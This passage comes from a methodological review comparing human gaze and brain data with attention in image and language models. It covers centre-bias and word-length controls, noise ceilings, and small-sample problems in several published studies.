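After the control, even an edge map scored slightly higher in the description task than the best trained model (66% against 63%). This comparison favours the edge map, because the researchers blurred it by the amount that maximised its score but did not blur the models' maps, which also score higher when blurred.

Some measures already allow for centre bias. Shuffled AUC compares the model's scores at fixated pixels with its scores at the places where people looked in other photographs, which also tend to be near the middle. NSS doesn't control for centre bias, although Kewenig and colleagues describe it as doing so. It compares fixated pixels with the average of the whole map, so a blob in the middle of every image would score well. Kewenig and colleagues also report information gain, which measures improvement over a centre-biased baseline.

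Controlling for the centre can remove real agreement too. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a viewer and a model may both attend to the centre because the subject is there. The partial correlation excludes this overlap, so it is a cautious estimate of how much the model's map adds. Researchers should report it alongside the ordinary correlation.

### Length, frequency and position in reading

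In reading, the counterparts of the centre prior are a word's length, frequency and position in the sentence. Readers look longer at long and rare words and often skip short, common ones. Language models split long and rare words into more tokens, so summing attention scores over each word's tokens tends to give those words more attention. Many models also give the first token a large share of attention, whatever it is.

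Suppose that word length correlates with fixation times at 0.6 and with a model's attention scores at 0.5, and that the scores correlate with fixation times at 0.4. Word length then predicts fixation times better than the scores do, and the partial correlation between scores and fixation times, controlling for word length, is only 0.14.

To control for several properties at once, the researcher ranks the words by each property, uses linear regression to predict the human and model attention ranks from these property ranks, and correlates the two sets of prediction errors. Each added property removes one degree of freedom from the significance test. In a 20-word sentence, controlling for word length, frequency and position raises the critical value from 0.44 to 0.48.

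Whether to control for word frequency depends on the claim. A rare word may hold a reader's gaze because it is informative, and a model may attend to it for the same reason. Controlling for frequency would remove that agreement. The control is appropriate if the claim is that the model identifies which words are important in a particular sentence, because a word's frequency is the same in every sentence.

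*Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* compares its model with two earlier neural networks and with other programmers, but not with a simple predictor like word length. Agreement was lowest on the C programs, both between the model and people and among people. One explanation the paper suggests is that C uses shorter and less meaningful words. If long words attract more gaze, programs with little variation in word length would also show less agreement. A baseline using only word length would help separate these explanations.

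### How high could a model score?

A model can exceed the upper bound of 0.248 in the description task because both viewers' maps in each pair contain noise, such as stray glances and eye-tracker errors, while a model's map may contain none.

To see how high a model could score, treat each viewer's map as a mixture of a pattern that all viewers share and a part that is unique to that viewer:

h = √c · t + √(1 − c) · e.

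Here t is the shared pattern and e the unique part, both with a variance of 1. Two viewers' maps share only t, so they correlate at √c × √c = c. A model that predicted t perfectly would correlate with each viewer's map at √c. With c = 0.248, the published upper bound, √c is 0.50, twice that bound. The best trained model's score of 0.222 is 89% of the published bound, but only about 45% of what a perfect model could reach.

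This also explains how the centre prior could reach 94% of the upper bound without any information about the photograph. Averaging over thousands of recordings removes almost all of its noise, and its score is only 47% of the maximum.

Researchers build human ceilings in several ways. The table applies the previous section's formula for averaged maps to the 22 viewers in the description task. Only 0.25 and 0.22 are published values. The rest are calculations that hold approximately for ranks.

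| Ceiling | Value | Best trained model's score | Model as % of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One viewer against another | 0.25 | 0.22 against single viewers | 89% |
| One viewer against the average of the other 21 (leave-one-out) | 0.47 | 0.22 against single viewers | 48% |
| Perfect model against single viewers | 0.50 | 0.22 against single viewers | 45% |
| Average of 11 viewers against the average of the other 11 (split-half) | 0.78 | 0.42 against the average of all 22 | 53% |
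| Perfect model against the average of all 22 | 0.94 | 0.42 against the average of all 22 | 45% |

The leave-one-out ceiling is close to the maximum because an average of 21 viewers contains little noise. The split-half ceiling is too low because both halves are noisier than the average of all 22 viewers. Christian and colleagues used split-half ceilings for their five additional measures, where they compared models with averaged maps. The worst mistake is to mix rows, such as by dividing a model's score against the average map (0.42) by the correlation between two viewers (0.25), which would give 169%.

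A ceiling based on pairs of people also makes a model look better when the eye tracker is less accurate. Suppose a less accurate tracker halved the correlation between viewers, from 0.248 to 0.124. The model's score would fall only by a factor of √2, from 0.222 to 0.157, because the extra noise would affect only one of the two maps being compared. The model would rise from 89% to 127% of the ceiling, while its share of √c would stay at 45%.

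√c is only an approximate maximum. Agreement between viewers varies from one photograph to another, and the square root of an average is higher than the average of the square roots. If two viewers correlated at 0.1 on half the photographs and at 0.4 on the rest, a perfect model would average 0.47, not the 0.50 obtained from their average correlation of 0.25. The unique part of a viewer's map may also include stable habits, such as looking at faces first, and a model that predicted these habits could exceed √c.

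### Human ceilings in two published studies

Kewenig and colleagues used two different ceilings. For gaze, recorded with webcams, they correlated each of 200 participants with each of the others and got an average of 0.32. For ratings, they correlated each participant with the average of the other 199 and got 0.58. They describe the results in both cases as a share of variance explained.

| Comparison | Model's score | Ceiling | Score ÷ ceiling | Squared | Published percentage |
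|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze, BLIP (attention between words and image) | 0.27 | 0.32 | 84% | 71% | 70% |
| Gaze, CLIP | 0.233 | 0.32 | 73% | 53% | 52% |
| Ratings, FLAVA | 0.42 | 0.58 | 72% | 52% | 72% |

The published percentages for gaze match the squared ratio, while the one for ratings matches the unsquared ratio, so the 70% and the 72% are on different scales.

Both are also too high as shares of the variance that a model could explain. If BLIP's 0.27 is its average correlation with individual viewers, a perfect model's correlation would be √0.32, or 0.57, and BLIP explains 0.27²/0.32, or 23%, of the explainable variance. If 0.27 is BLIP's correlation with the average of all 200 viewers, the share is about 7%.

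FLAVA's correlation of 0.42 is with the average rating of all 200 participants. That average contains so little noise that a perfect model's correlation with it would be above 0.99, so FLAVA explains about 18% of the explainable variance. An analysis of single ratings in the same study gives a similar result. FLAVA explained 7.6% of their variance, and a leave-one-out ceiling of 0.58 implies a maximum of about 34%, so FLAVA explained 22% of the explainable variance.

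*Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* also bases its human reference on pairs of people. It replaces the model's predictions with one programmer's gaze times and correlates them with each other programmer's gaze times.

| Dataset | Human reference (ρ) | Model (ρ) | Model as % of reference | Model as % of √reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, whole projects | 0.38 | 0.47 | 124% | 77% |
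| C, finding bugs | 0.29 | 0.34 | 116% | 63% |
| Java, professional programmers | 0.46 | 0.49 | 106% | 72% |

The paper correctly explains that the model can exceed the reference because it estimates attention across people, while each person's gaze has its own quirks. But it also calls a score near the reference an excellent benchmark and says a model is unlikely to exceed it by much. By the square-root rule, a perfect model would exceed it by 48% to 85%. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the model's input includes the words that people fixated.

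Baselines and ceilings can be compared on one scale if both are expressed as percentages of variance explained. In the description task of Christian and colleagues, a perfect model would explain about 24.8% of the variance in the ranks of a single viewer's map. The centre prior explains 5.4%. Adding the map from the convolutional encoder with an LSTM decoder raises this to about 6.6%, and adding Molmo's map instead raises it to about 8.5%. The encoder-decoder map therefore closes about 6% of the gap between the centre prior and a perfect model, and Molmo's map closes about 16%.

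## Does closer agreement with people go with better model performance?

Many studies of attention maps also correlate human–model agreement with the model's accuracy. A positive correlation would suggest that models do better when they attend to what people attend to. Each observation is a whole item or model, so a study that measures attention on thousands of words may have only five or six observations for this test.

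| Items or models | Critical value of ρ | True ρ needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | nearly 1 |
| 6 | 0.89 | above 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.65 | about 0.8 |
| 17 | 0.48 | about 0.65 |
| 32 | 0.35 | about 0.5 |

With six models, the correlation is significant only if the rankings by agreement and by accuracy differ by no more than two separate swaps of neighbouring models. If the true correlation were 0.5, the test would detect it only about 10% of the time. Models are also rarely independent. Several may come from one company or share training data, and greater size may raise both agreement and accuracy.

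Studies usually have more items than models, but a model's answer to each item is often scored only as right or wrong, so many items tie. Because of these ties, ρ can't exceed about √(3p(1 − p)) when the model is right on a share p of the items. This limit is 0.87 when p is 50%, 0.52 when it is 90% and 0.38 when it is 95%. Item difficulty can also create a correlation, even if agreement with people doesn't help the model. In an easy item, people and the model may attend to the same words because the important ones stand out, and the model may answer correctly because the item is easy.

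### Five models that write code

*Is Model Attention Aligned with Human Attention?* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the first version of a study of code generation, compared five models on 164 short programming tasks. Two programmers marked the important words in each task description. Agreement was the share of these words among the model's ten highest-scoring words. Accuracy was the share of tasks the model solved in at least one of ten attempts. The table shows agreement for two perturbation methods, SHAP and BERT masking, which replaces a word with another model's guess.

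| Model | Tasks solved | Agreement, BERT masking | Agreement, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 36.6% | 20.8% | 26.8% |
| InCoder | 27.8% | 22.6% | 25.6% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 24.2% | 26.2% |
| PolyCoder | 9.8% | 24.4% | 25.8% |
| CodeParrot | 8.0% | 18.7% | 25.7% |

The models are the right unit for testing whether more accurate models agree better with programmers. But there are only five, so the correlation could have been significant only if the rankings by accuracy and by agreement matched perfectly or were exactly reversed. The figures in the table give a ρ of 0 for BERT masking and 0.4 for SHAP. The published p-values are 0.553 and 0.866. Five untied observations can't produce either value, so the researchers probably used slightly different scores.

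The models also hardly differ in agreement by SHAP. The highest and lowest are only 1.2 percentage points apart. A task has about 13 marked words on average, so chance alone gives each model's average over 164 tasks a standard error of roughly 1 point. The order of the five models by SHAP could easily be noise. The abstract nevertheless claims that there is no correlation between accuracy and alignment, while the body of the paper states more carefully that there is no statistical evidence of one.

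The published version no longer addresses this question. Kou and colleagues examined 211 wrong solutions by hand, 172 from CodeGen and 39 from GPT-4, and judged that attention could explain 57 of them (27%). In 25 of those 57, the model attended to the right word but misinterpreted it. For example, CodeGen attended to "bell" in a request for a Bell number, then wrote code for a factorial. In the other 32, or 15% of all the errors, the model failed to attend to something important. Another abstract of the work, *Do Code Generation Models Think Like Us?* (2024), gives 35% of 273 errors, so the share depends on the sample and how the researchers classify errors.

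This analysis includes no correct solutions. In the first version, the models' top 20 words covered less than half of the words that programmers had marked, so models must often miss important words even when they solve a task. To show that missed words go with errors, someone would have to examine correct and incorrect solutions without knowing which was which, and find missed words more often in the incorrect ones.

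### Thirty-two film plots

Sood and colleagues used documents as the unit of analysis. They trained networks of three designs (LSTM, convolutional and XLNet) to answer multiple-choice questions about film plots, and took the nine best networks of each design. For each of 32 documents, they measured the divergence between the networks' and the readers' average attention, and counted how many of the nine networks answered correctly. A negative correlation between the two measures means that more networks were right on documents where their attention was closer to people's.

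| Design | Accuracy on the validation set | ρ between divergence and number correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84% | −0.73 | below 0.001 |
| Convolutional | 83% | −0.72 | below 0.001 |
| XLNet | 91% | −0.16 | 0.381 |

The unit of analysis fits a claim about which documents a design handles well, but the way the researchers chose the documents and their readers is a problem. They took 16 hard documents, which most of the LSTM and convolutional networks had got wrong, and 16 easy ones, which most had got right, then recorded different people reading each set. Five new participants read all the easy documents. The people who read the hard ones also did two other tasks in the same session, one of which required them to answer from memory without the text, and this could have changed how they read.

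A difference between the two sets could produce the whole correlation. Suppose every hard document has a higher divergence than every easy one, but within each set divergence is unrelated to the number of correct networks. The mean ranks of the two sets are then 8 above and 8 below the overall mean, so the expected size of ρ is 32 × 8² divided by 32 × (32² − 1)/12, or 0.75, which is almost exactly what the study found. The p-value doesn't show whether the correlation comes from attention or from differences in the readers or the session. Separate correlations within the 16 hard and the 16 easy documents would help, although each would have to reach about 0.5 to be significant.

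The choice of documents also makes the relation look stronger than it would in a random sample. The LSTM networks were right about 84% of the time, so documents that most of them get wrong are fairly rare, but they made up half of the sample.

The weak correlation for XLNet leaves open whether agreement matters, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.21 and nearly all the XLNet networks answered correctly, which leaves little variation to explain. Sood and colleagues also found that the LSTM networks' attention was significantly closer to people's than XLNet's was, although XLNet was more accurate. They conclude that similarity to people doesn't guarantee the best performance. One counterexample establishes this, but three designs are too few to show whether similarity and accuracy tend to go together.

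### Pairs of developers and models

Paltenghi and colleagues compared pairs of one developer and one model answering the same question about the same code. Each model answered each question three times. They used a t-test to check whether ρ was higher in pairs where both were right than in pairs where both were wrong. It was higher for InCoder (p = 2 × 10⁻¹¹), but the difference wasn't significant for CodeGen or GPT-J.

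The t-test assumes independent pairs, but these overlap heavily. The researchers measured attention between words in the prompt, which a left-to-right model computes before it generates an answer. A model's three answers to a question therefore share one attention map, and each developer's ρ is the same for all three.

Another test in the paper confirms that the analysis counted these copies separately. The researchers compared agreement between programming languages using the Mann-Whitney statistic, which can't exceed the product of the two sample sizes. With 40 sessions on C# and 36 on Python, the maximum is 1,440, but the published value for CodeGen is 10,334. Counting each session three times raises the maximum to 12,960.

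If the t-test for InCoder also counted everything three times, its t value is about √3 times too large, and the p-value should be nearer 0.0001. That is still strong evidence, but it doesn't allow for the other overlaps in the data. Each developer answered three or four questions, and all the questions came from five pieces of code, each in three programming languages. InCoder's agreement with developers was also significantly higher on C# than on Python. If it also answered more C# questions correctly, language alone could explain part of the difference.

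Comparing only these two groups of pairs also confuses the developer's success with the model's. Agreement might be higher because the developer understood the code, regardless of what the model answered. A mixed-effects model could use all four combinations of right and wrong answers, with terms for the developer, the question and the language.

The three models rank in the same order by agreement with people (0.22 for CodeGen, 0.20 for InCoder and 0.04 for GPT-J) as by their share of correct or partly correct answers (39%, 38% and 36%). With three models, the two orders would match or reverse perfectly by chance one time in three.

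Li and colleagues also studied summary quality using pairs, each consisting of a model and a Java method. After they filtered the pairs for statistical significance, too few remained to rule out a moderate relation between summary quality and agreement with people.

### Removing the heads that resemble people

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by changing the model. Pinier and colleagues did this with the 17 language models that completed sequences such as AAABAAA. They gave every attention head a brain score and a causal score. The brain score used electrical activity recorded from people's scalps while they looked at the symbols. The researchers measured how much this activity differed between each pair of the eight patterns, did the same for the head's output, and correlated the two lists of 28 differences. For the causal score, they scrambled the pattern in a prompt, restored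 one head's output from an intact prompt, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

The two scores were almost unrelated. Across a model's heads, ρ averaged 0.017 and ranged from −0.017 to 0.077. In Llama-3.1-70B it was 0.03, just above the critical value for 5,120 heads. Noise in the brain recordings probably weakened the relation, but it can hardly explain a value this low. Even if only a tenth of the variation in brain scores were signal, the correlation without noise would be about 0.05.

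The researchers then removed heads in order of each score, by setting their output to zero, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. They also ranked heads by how closely their attention matched the two profiles described earlier, one for repeated symbols and one for novelty. The novelty heads are those whose attention shifted between patterns as people's gaze did.

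| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss over random removal (percentage points) | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Largest causal effect | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Highest brain score | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Attention to repeated symbols | 11.2 | 15.5% |
| Novelty heads | at most 0.3 | – |

Removing heads with high brain scores hurt performance more than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models, so resemblance to brain activity gave some indication of which heads mattered. But removing novelty heads usually did less damage than removing random ones, by 14 points once 30% of the heads were gone. Llama-3.1-70B solved 63.5% of the problems without its 800 most novelty-like heads, compared with 71.5% when intact and under 50% after typical random removals. Heads that favoured repeated symbols mattered more, although their attention shifted in the opposite direction to people's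 gaze.

Removing the novelty heads did less damage than removing random heads, but this doesn't show that the novelty heads were a hindrance or that they do nothing. A random set of 800 heads will include some that the model needs, and the novelty set apparently left out most of these. Other heads may also take over when the novelty heads are missing. The researchers didn't match the random heads by layer, so some of the difference could come from where the novelty heads are in the network. Most of the 17 models also belong to the Llama and Qwen families, so their consistency is less impressive than that of 17 unrelated models would be.

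Pinier and colleagues tested whether novelty heads in Llama-3.1-70B were needed for eight other tasks, including retrieval and working out what a pronoun refers to. Removing these heads did less damage than a typical random removal on seven of the tasks, and about the same damage on ordinary prose.

In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that appears only once is also the answer. People looked at this symbol, and both the novelty heads and the heads with the largest causal effect attended to it. A map of where a head attends therefore can't show whether the model uses the information there.

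### What different claims need

A researcher can show that model and human attention maps are similar without accuracy data. The average correlation across items has to be higher than the correlations for mismatched maps and for simple predictors such as word length.

To show that a model relies on the same words as people, a researcher has to change the input or the model and observe the output. One way is to replace the words people looked at longest with plausible alternatives, then do the same with words of similar length, frequency and position that people mostly skipped. If the model relies on the same words as people, the first change should affect its answers more. SHAP measures effects on the output, so a correlation between SHAP scores and gaze is closer to this claim than a correlation between attention weights and gaze. Removing heads, as Pinier and colleagues did, tests the narrower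 question of whether the human-like heads matter, since a model could rely on the same words as people through heads whose attention maps don't resemble human gaze.

The claim that a more human-like model would perform better needs a training experiment. Even a valid correlation between agreement and accuracy can't support it, because both could result from easy items or larger models. In a 2026 study by Merlin and Toneva, language models became worse at other tasks after being trained to predict brain activity poorly. Pinier and colleagues argue that this doesn't conflict with their own result, because removing a few attention heads is a different test from retraining, which changes a network's representations. Merlin and Toneva's result also doesn't show that training a model to be more human-like than usual would make it better than usual.

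*CogAdapt* tries to improve code models using recordings of 37 people reading 32 Java programs. It uses the recordings to decide which training examples and tokens to emphasise, and combines them with the model's own responses to choose which layers to update. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the two models tested solved 10.9 and 6.3 percentage points more problems at the first attempt than after ordinary fine-tuning of all the layers.

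This comparison changes several things at once. Updating only some of the layers might help by itself, for example by preventing overfitting. The new tasks also use the human data only indirectly. To set the emphasis on whole examples, a regression fitted to the 32 programs predicts brain activity from eight properties of the code, such as its length and depth of nesting, and then scores new programs by those properties. The score may measure little more than code complexity.

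To isolate the human contribution, the researchers could keep the whole procedure but shuffle the recordings among the programs, much as Knights trained a control network on the attention maps of other photographs. A second control could weight the examples by code length alone. Each version needs several training runs, and the researchers should also measure whether the model's attention moved closer to people's. If accuracy rose without any change in agreement, something other than closer agreement caused the improvement.
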